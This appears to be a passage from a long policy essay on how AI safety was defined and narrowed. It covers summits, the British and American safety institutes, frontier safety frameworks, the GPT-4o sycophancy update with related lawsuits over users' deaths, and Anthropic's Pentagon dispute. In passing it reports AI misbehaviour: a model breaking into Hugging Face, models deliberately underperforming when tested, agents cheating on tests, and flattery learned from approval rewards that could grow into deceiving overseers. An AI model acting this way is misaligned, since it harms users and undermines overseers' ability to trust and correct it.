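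Federal pressure was only one reason for Colorado's retreat. Polis had been asking for changes since 2024, long before the lawsuit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the new law to wider concern about overregulation, which was also evident in the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

California's law also gave opponents less to object to. Colorado's act would have imposed new duties on employers, lenders and many other organizations. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, and according to its findings, the major ones had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. It also accommodates federal action. It doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers satisfy its incident reporting rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Comparing the two laws therefore can't show whether the hostility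 was to rules on discrimination or to rules that cost many businesses money.

Two federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 address catastrophic risk: Senator Sanders's bill to pause AI development and the legislation Amodei proposed in November. Both concern what models can do and how quickly companies build them. Pausing development of new models would not by itself stop employers from using biased screening tools they already have.

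## Government safety institutes and AI summits

A government can influence which AI harms get attention without passing a law, by deciding what its experts study. In November 2023, Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute the same week, both focused on frontier models.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations, academics and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories, who included trade union federations and Amnesty International, objected to a closed event where a few companies could shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say. They also called the agenda "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'"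 of frontier systems. They wanted the summit to address algorithms that fire people, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They argued that tackling present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged significant risks in areas such as housing, employment and justice. They agreed that fairness, bias mitigation and privacy need attention, and called all these issues "critically important", but mostly left them to existing international efforts. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies to deal with them. The signatories of the letter were therefore right about the plan of work, though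 the declaration included many of their concerns.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. They dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Frontier risk was still a major topic. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate through their safety institutes. The American institute published its strategy as the summit opened, according to MeriTalk.

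France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It added culture, the future of work and AI in the public interest to the agenda, and made safety part of a wider theme of trust. The United States left its own safety institute out of its delegation. Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation, and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, as Fortune (2025) reported. Britain didn't sign either, complaining that the text included too little on national security and was unclear about global governance. Afterwards Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the phrase campaigners had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

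India named the February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, alongside subjects such as skills, science, social inclusion and wider access to computing power. Companies had made promises about severe risks in Seoul, but in New Delhi they promised to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

If talk of catastrophe had been keeping discrimination and surveillance off the agenda, as in the distraction argument, those two subjects should have gained the most attention as that talk receded. Inclusion and work did get more attention, but so did investment, innovation and access to the technology, and no summit made wrongful arrests or biased hiring its main subject. The summits are a poor test of the argument, because each host had its own interests and governments were increasingly competing for AI investment.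 They do suggest that economic opportunity competes with both kinds of harm for attention.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains that Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, would chair the group writing it. The group was to summarize existing research without recommending policies.

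The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Both editions group risks under the same three headings, but the second covers fewer risks.

| Heading | Risks with their own section in 2025 | Risks with their own section in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | Fake content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
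| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs; unequal research capacity between countries; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Jobs; human autonomy |

The second edition covered only emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, so it dropped the sections on bias and privacy, along with those on market concentration, copyright and the environment. The EU's drafters had used a similar test when they took discrimination off the main list in their code of practice.

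Novelty explains which risks stayed and which were dropped better than the distinction between catastrophe and deployment harm does. Biased software and privacy violations, which were dropped, are much older than today's models. Job losses stayed even though they come from ordinary use, and so did risks to autonomy, such as overreliance on AI and emotional dependence on chatbots. But an old kind of harm can take a new form. Gao and colleagues found that the applicants a model disadvantages vary from model to model, so earlier findings may not hold for a new one.

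### Britain replaces safety with security

Britain's institute started with a broad remit for a body that studied only advanced AI. When Sunak's government launched it, the UK government said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. It planned to test models in four areas:

- Abilities that could help someone misuse a model, for example in cybercrime or chemistry.
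- Effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation.
- The strength of safeguards against misuse and of the system's own security.
- Abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving overseers or copying itself.

The institute could run national security tests that outsiders couldn't, because the tests required access to very sensitive knowledge. But it was not a regulator and would not decide whether companies could release a model.

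On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling in other ways.

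Ministers and officials played down the change. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security "from the start". Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the four areas set out in 2023, one of which included discrimination. It is more accurate as a description of priorities, since the other three areas were much closer to security.

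Kyle named two alternatives for work on bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a program that supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations are using AI responsibly. Both could help an employer with a biased hiring tool. But as he described them, neither replaces the plan for a government body to test the most advanced models for discrimination, often before release.

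People on both sides of the dispute criticized the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, worried about a shift from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the technology industry, pointed to the government institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned that frontier models used in defense could themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

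The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It explained that "security" usually implies an adversary, while "safety" also covers faults in the thing itself, such as a defect in an aircraft. If the institute took its new name literally, it might neglect loss of control, which needs no attacker. Kyle guarded against this in his letter. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he wrote that the models themselves might pose risks and that Britain could not ignore them.

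The AI Security Institute now describes its mission on its *About us* page as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covers hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and abilities relevant to loss of control. It also covers people's emotional reliance on chatbots and AI's power to change political opinions, which the institute's researchers helped test in experiments with almost 77,000 people. The institute therefore still studies some social effects, including manipulation, which a hostile state could exploit, but it has given up its focus on bias.

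### The United States changes the name twice

The American institute, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up in November 2023, had a wider mandate than Britain's. According to *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), the mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. After taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered a new policy whose goal was AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

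In early March, NIST introduced a new cooperation agreement for outside scientists working with the institute, according to Biometric Update. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills NIST expected of them and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", as Smith (2025) describes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*.

The meaning of "bias" had changed. A model has an ideological bias if it slants its answers to political questions, and a discriminatory one if it ranks Black applicants lower than equally qualified white ones. Efforts to reduce discriminatory bias could look like ideological bias, so a developer who adjusts a model to treat racial groups more equally might be accused of engineering a social agenda. In July 2025, Trump barred the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according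 to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29 that the institute would keep "safety" in its new name and, according to an early draft of the announcement, largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

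Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for back doors in foreign systems, help industry write voluntary standards and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. He didn't mention discrimination, privacy or loss of control in his announcement.

| | First stated remit | Remit after the 2025 change |
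|---|---|---|
| Britain | Misuse; effects on society, including discrimination and privacy; safeguards; loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime; risks from models themselves; no focus on bias or free speech |
| United States | A broad range, from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills | National security risks that officials consider demonstrable; foreign AI; voluntary standards; opposition to burdensome foreign rules |

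The second American change altered CAISI's name far more than its work. On September 29, 2026, Trump issued an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The official term could now cover even a program that sorts résumés. Some agencies still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

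The center's published work matches its security remit. It includes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, research on AI agents that cheat in tests, and guidance on the statistics of evaluations. In May 2026, the center agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

It is unclear how much of this testing the public will see. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) claims that officials moved the results into a classified process in June. No official source confirms this, and the center listed on its website an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only on June 16. If the claim is right about American models, the public could end up knowing more about the dangers of Chinese models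 than of American ones.

Some work on wider effects continues at NIST. In May 2026, it dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organizations and set up six task groups within the consortium. One is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts. Another has "Bias Effects" in its name, but NIST says its purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

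### The warning about a broad definition

In March 2024, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the White House, discussed what "safety" should cover. One attendee told Albergotti about a worry that a broad definition would group inherently political matters, such as content moderation, with uncontested ones, such as preventing biological weapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

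Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about extinction for years, wanted the work of keeping AI from killing everyone to have a different name from the work of making banks' AI lend fairly. Albergotti agreed, and argued that the same people shouldn't do both because combining them would expose both to toxic politics and make either effort less likely to succeed.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety had always been a broad term and that Britain was the one trying to narrow it. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris had called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", which included threats to individuals as well as to humanity. Nelson thought some issues on the American list, such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, had support in both parties.

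The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (May 2024) advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute to define safety broadly, covering near-term and long-term risks, and simple systems as well as frontier models. Its main reason was that safety depends on the organizations around a technology, as the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island disasters had shown. It also cited a review in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. An institute with a narrow scope would have added to the most common kind of testing.

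The warning about the word "safety" proved correct. Within a year of the meeting, NIST dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness", and by June 2025 the institute's name no longer included "safety". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nonetheless saw the institute's core mission continuing, with support from both parties.

Albergotti was mostly wrong to fear that the broad definition of safety would damage work on weapons. Testing for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons survived both changes of name, and NIST restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security in 2026. Officials could separate the parts of safety they wanted from the rest, and they called those parts security. Work on discrimination did lose its place. Loss of control also disappeared from the American remit, perhaps because officials in 2025 didn't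 regard it as a demonstrable risk. That view would be harder to defend after the incidents of summer 2026.

A narrow definition might not have avoided the trouble either. Britain's institute always had a narrower focus than the American one, yet it changed its name first. In Paris, Vance objected to regulation in general, which would include rules on catastrophic risk, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though it focused on catastrophe. So catastrophic risk is politically uncontested for at most a few dangers, such as biological weapons, and even then only until someone proposes to restrict what companies may build.

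Some people concerned with present harms had their own reasons to reject the broad label "AI safety". Brian Chen, policy director at Data & Society, feared that it would turn demands for structural change into a routine of audits and standards. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) drew on a history of President Truman's efforts to protect Black Americans from mob violence. Because officials defined safety as freedom from "lawless" violence, reformers ended up improving police procedure, and the prison system grew. In Chen's view, campaigners for safe AI might likewise make surveillance of workers fairer without asking whether employers should monitor them at all.

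The outcome for discrimination was worse than Chen had predicted, because the two institutes stopped emphasizing even the audits he considered inadequate. Albergotti's proposal for separate bodies for separate risks could have protected that work if governments had funded both. Kyle pointed to other programs in his department, but Lutnick's announcement named no one to take over the American institute's work on discrimination.

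## AI companies' safety frameworks and harm to chatbot users

AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, so their internal rules help determine which harms anyone looks for before release. The most detailed rules are in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York. The frameworks leave out most harm to chatbot users. Companies deal with that harm through usage policies and product design, and families have sued some of them over it.

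### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure step by step. For biological weapons, it works like this:

1. OpenAI chooses a severe harm, meaning one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. It defines the capability that would enable the harm. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
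3. It tests for the capability. Automated tests have scores, fixed in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses requests, because attackers might get around the refusals. Experts can follow up with slower studies, including laboratory work.
4. It applies safeguards, such as refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring of users, and access only for people it trusts. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development.
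5. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

The Critical threshold first mattered in practice on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached it for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

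Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused work on Astra and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitor examines the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. This takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. A company can use a framework to hold back a dangerous model only if it suspects the danger early enough to look for it.

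Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't unconditionally promise to follow the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

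Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls it an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. For weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does cover external tests as well as the company's own, and whether the model recognized tests and deliberately did badly.

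| Company | Harm the framework is meant to prevent | Capabilities it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI |
| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research |
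| Google DeepMind | Severe risks from advanced models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; stealth |

These definitions are much narrower than the legal ones, which OpenAI and Anthropic address in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company complies with the law, covers risks down to roughly California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

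### Discrimination and persuasion

Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so they don't require a company to add safeguards if it finds that its model treats racial groups differently in hiring or housing. Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee but, as Silva describes it, not necessarily to a delay. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which may be held responsible for such outcomes.

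Discrimination rarely meets OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biased hiring software existed before 2021, so the risk isn't net new. Humiliation and unequal treatment don't count toward severity. Lost wages could in principle count as economic damage, but 20 million applicants would have to lose $10,000 each to reach $200 billion.

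OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and the top threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would rely on its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

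The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a problem can need a response from both society and OpenAI. He is right, and a model that met the old threshold plainly could cause severe harm. OpenAI could more easily have argued that nobody knew how to measure the danger. But even then, persuasion could have gone on the framework's second list, "research categories", which is for dangers that do not yet meet all the criteria. That list includes nuclear weapons but not persuasion.

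Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants. In a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to use no AI, talk to a model without explicit instructions to steer them, or talk to a model with such instructions. The researchers then measured changes in their attitudes and behavior. They still call the manipulation threshold exploratory.

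The two companies disagree mainly about what testing before release can achieve. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess manipulation, so OpenAI included it in its 2026 compliance document. That document sets three levels of severity each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release, since an influence operation depends on who runs it and whom it reaches.

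### The update that made GPT-4o too agreeable

On April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

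In a post that May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Developers refine a chatbot by training it to earn higher scores, called rewards. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also thought other changes, including to the model's memory of past conversations, may have made the problem worse.

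The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, and the company released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI could fully comply with its framework and still release this update. The framework covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but this one mainly made the model more sycophantic. Google DeepMind's manipulation category might not have covered it either, because nobody was misusing the model. The closest thing to a suitable test in Google DeepMind's 2026 study is the group that talked to a model that had not been instructed to steer them. Even that test could understate the problem, since a sycophantic model mostly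 strengthens beliefs that people already hold.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations, and that the company cut short safety testing of GPT-4o in 2024 to release it before a competitor's product.

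OpenAI denies responsibility. It has argued in court that the user had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. But the company had admitted publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

He died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His parents' claim is about how OpenAI designed GPT-4o from the beginning, including its warm, humanlike manner and its tendency to agree. The update is better evidence of how training can produce excessive agreement than of what caused any particular death.

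Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and the others concern people who say ChatGPT fed their delusions or harmed them psychologically in other ways. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle several families' claims, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death. In August 2026, OpenAI still faced multiple lawsuits over young people who were harmed or died, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

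By then, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, software that estimates users' ages, and special rules for how its models treat people under 18. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version with stronger protections and features to promote healthy use. The company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software judges them to be under 18.

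Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk. The group found failures in five key areas, according to an October report by Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Later that month, OpenAI said it would give under-18s less practical information about weapons and promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *ChatGPT teen safety*.

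### A product problem and a training problem

People who see AI's risks as side effects of deployment attribute these cases to the product and the company that sells it. OpenAI offered teenagers a chatbot that remembers them, sounds caring and is available all night. It also had a commercial reason to keep the chatbot pleasant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old one back for paying customers within days. People who hold this view would recommend age checks, limits on long conversations, referral to people who can help, independent testing, and liability for harm.

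AI safety researchers would first look at what the model was rewarded for. OpenAI wanted a model that was good for its users, but trained it partly on whether they clicked a thumbs-up. The hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need had a similar flaw. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic warned about rewarding approval. They found that people sometimes prefer a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can make a model more flattering. The concern is greater for more capable models, because one that seeks approval might learn to deceive the people who check its work. If this explanation is right, the remedies would include better training targets, tests for flattery before release, and research on what a model has actually learned to pursue.

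Neither set of remedies can replace the other. An age check wouldn't protect adults like those in the November lawsuits. A filter that catches suicidal conversations might prevent deaths, but the model would be just as likely to flatter an investor about a bad plan or a researcher about an unsafe experiment. Better training wouldn't settle whether a 14-year-old should be able to confide in a commercial product for hours a day, and companies would still have the same incentive to reward whatever keeps customers coming back.

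The case strengthens the argument that present harms and catastrophic risks share technical causes. Safety researchers had already studied the flaw that led the update to encourage people's impulses, because they feared its effects in more powerful systems. The deaths still differ in kind from an AI takeover, since a model can flatter people without having any plan, and OpenAI could withdraw this model whenever it chose.

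### Should safety include psychological harm?

Much of this harm would count as a safety issue under a proposal by Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) in *Risk of What?*. They point out that safety engineers have mostly worked to prevent physical harm, and propose adding psychological harm, both cognitive and emotional, because AI systems that generate text can manipulate people or produce toxic content. Lawmakers have already taken a similar step by regulating social media partly for its psychological risks.

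Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of democracy, out of safety assessments. Engineers assess a risk by identifying a harm and estimating its likelihood and severity. Psychologists have developed ways to do this for psychological harm, but Fearnley and colleagues think the method couldn't handle systemic harms. "Safe AI" would then mean AI with an acceptable risk of physical and psychological harm, while "ethical AI" would also cover social, political and economic harm. For example, a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions would be unsafe, while a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women would be unethical, and perhaps also unsafe if it caused enough distress.

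This boundary has a practical rather than a moral basis, because it depends on what engineers can currently assess. Measuring how often a tool rejects women is probably easier than measuring how much a chatbot contributes to someone's despair. Discrimination that builds up across many institutions is harder to assess, which is an argument for leaving out systemic harm in general, but it doesn't justify leaving out a measured gap in one product.

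Fearnley and Habli call the inclusion of milder harms to mental wellbeing "vertical" concept creep, in which a word comes to cover less severe cases. The psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced the idea, gave the example of bullying, which once meant repeated, intentional aggression and now often includes single or unintentional acts. Broadening a word can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also make the worst cases seem less serious.

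Suicide doesn't raise this problem, because deaths have always counted as a safety issue. The proposal would matter more earlier, when a user is becoming dependent or losing touch with reality and a company could still intervene.

### Testing the case for separate processes

Companies have a reasonable argument for dealing with catastrophe separately. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company can learn from complaints about flattery after it releases a model, but it has to decide how to prevent an engineered pandemic before release. A framework that covered every harm might also draw attention away from the few tests that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

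The April update partly supports this argument. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. Monitoring after release worked about as well as anyone could expect for behavior so easy to see.

Withdrawing a model works less well for the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which took place in private over weeks or months, and it can't undo a death. Usage policies are also a poor remedy because they are rules for users. The flattery came from OpenAI's own training, and users could encounter it without breaking any rule.

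Individual deaths could also add up. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Most of them would presumably have been in distress anyway. But suppose, hypothetically, that a badly trained model raised their chance of dying by 1 in 500. About 2,400 more people would die, enough to meet OpenAI's numerical definition of severe harm. California's law on catastrophic risk would probably not count these deaths, because they would not result from a single incident. The main obstacle to counting them under OpenAI's framework would be its requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. If the company noticed the deaths, it could prevent more by withdrawing the model.

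Such harm would be hard to notice, since more than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year and few of their families know what they told a chatbot. This is a good reason to test for the behavior before release, even if the test belongs in a separate process. After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. That October, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI has therefore accepted that it must also consider some harms far below its catastrophe threshold before releasing a model.

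Separate processes for catastrophic risks and harm to users are defensible if both can stop a release. In April 2025, a model that could help make a biological weapon would have faced a formal threshold and a safety group with its own procedure. For a model that flattered unstable people, the check was a few testers who vaguely sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposes that governments set up an international institute for young people's safety with AI. Such an institute could develop better tests than any one company, but it might not be able to stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute already studies emotional reliance on chatbots and has no power to block a model.

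## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance

In 2026, the American government labelled Anthropic a national security risk over two clauses in its usage policy that barred the military from using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Surveillance is a good test of the two views of AI's risks because people on both sides fear it, some for what it already does to individuals and others because it could help a government seize power permanently.

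### The two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

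Anthropic gave different reasons for objecting to autonomous warfare and to surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that better models might remove. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The legal concern would be greater if Claude worked perfectly. In his January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

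The Pentagon denied that it wanted either. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance". Government agencies can legally buy some personal data from brokers, and Tech Policy Press thought the treatment of such data was central to the dispute.

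On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to accept, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. DW reported that Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

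### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its use, among other things |
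| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The evidence also showed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. This contradicted the government's main technical argument, a Pentagon memo's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. A week later, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

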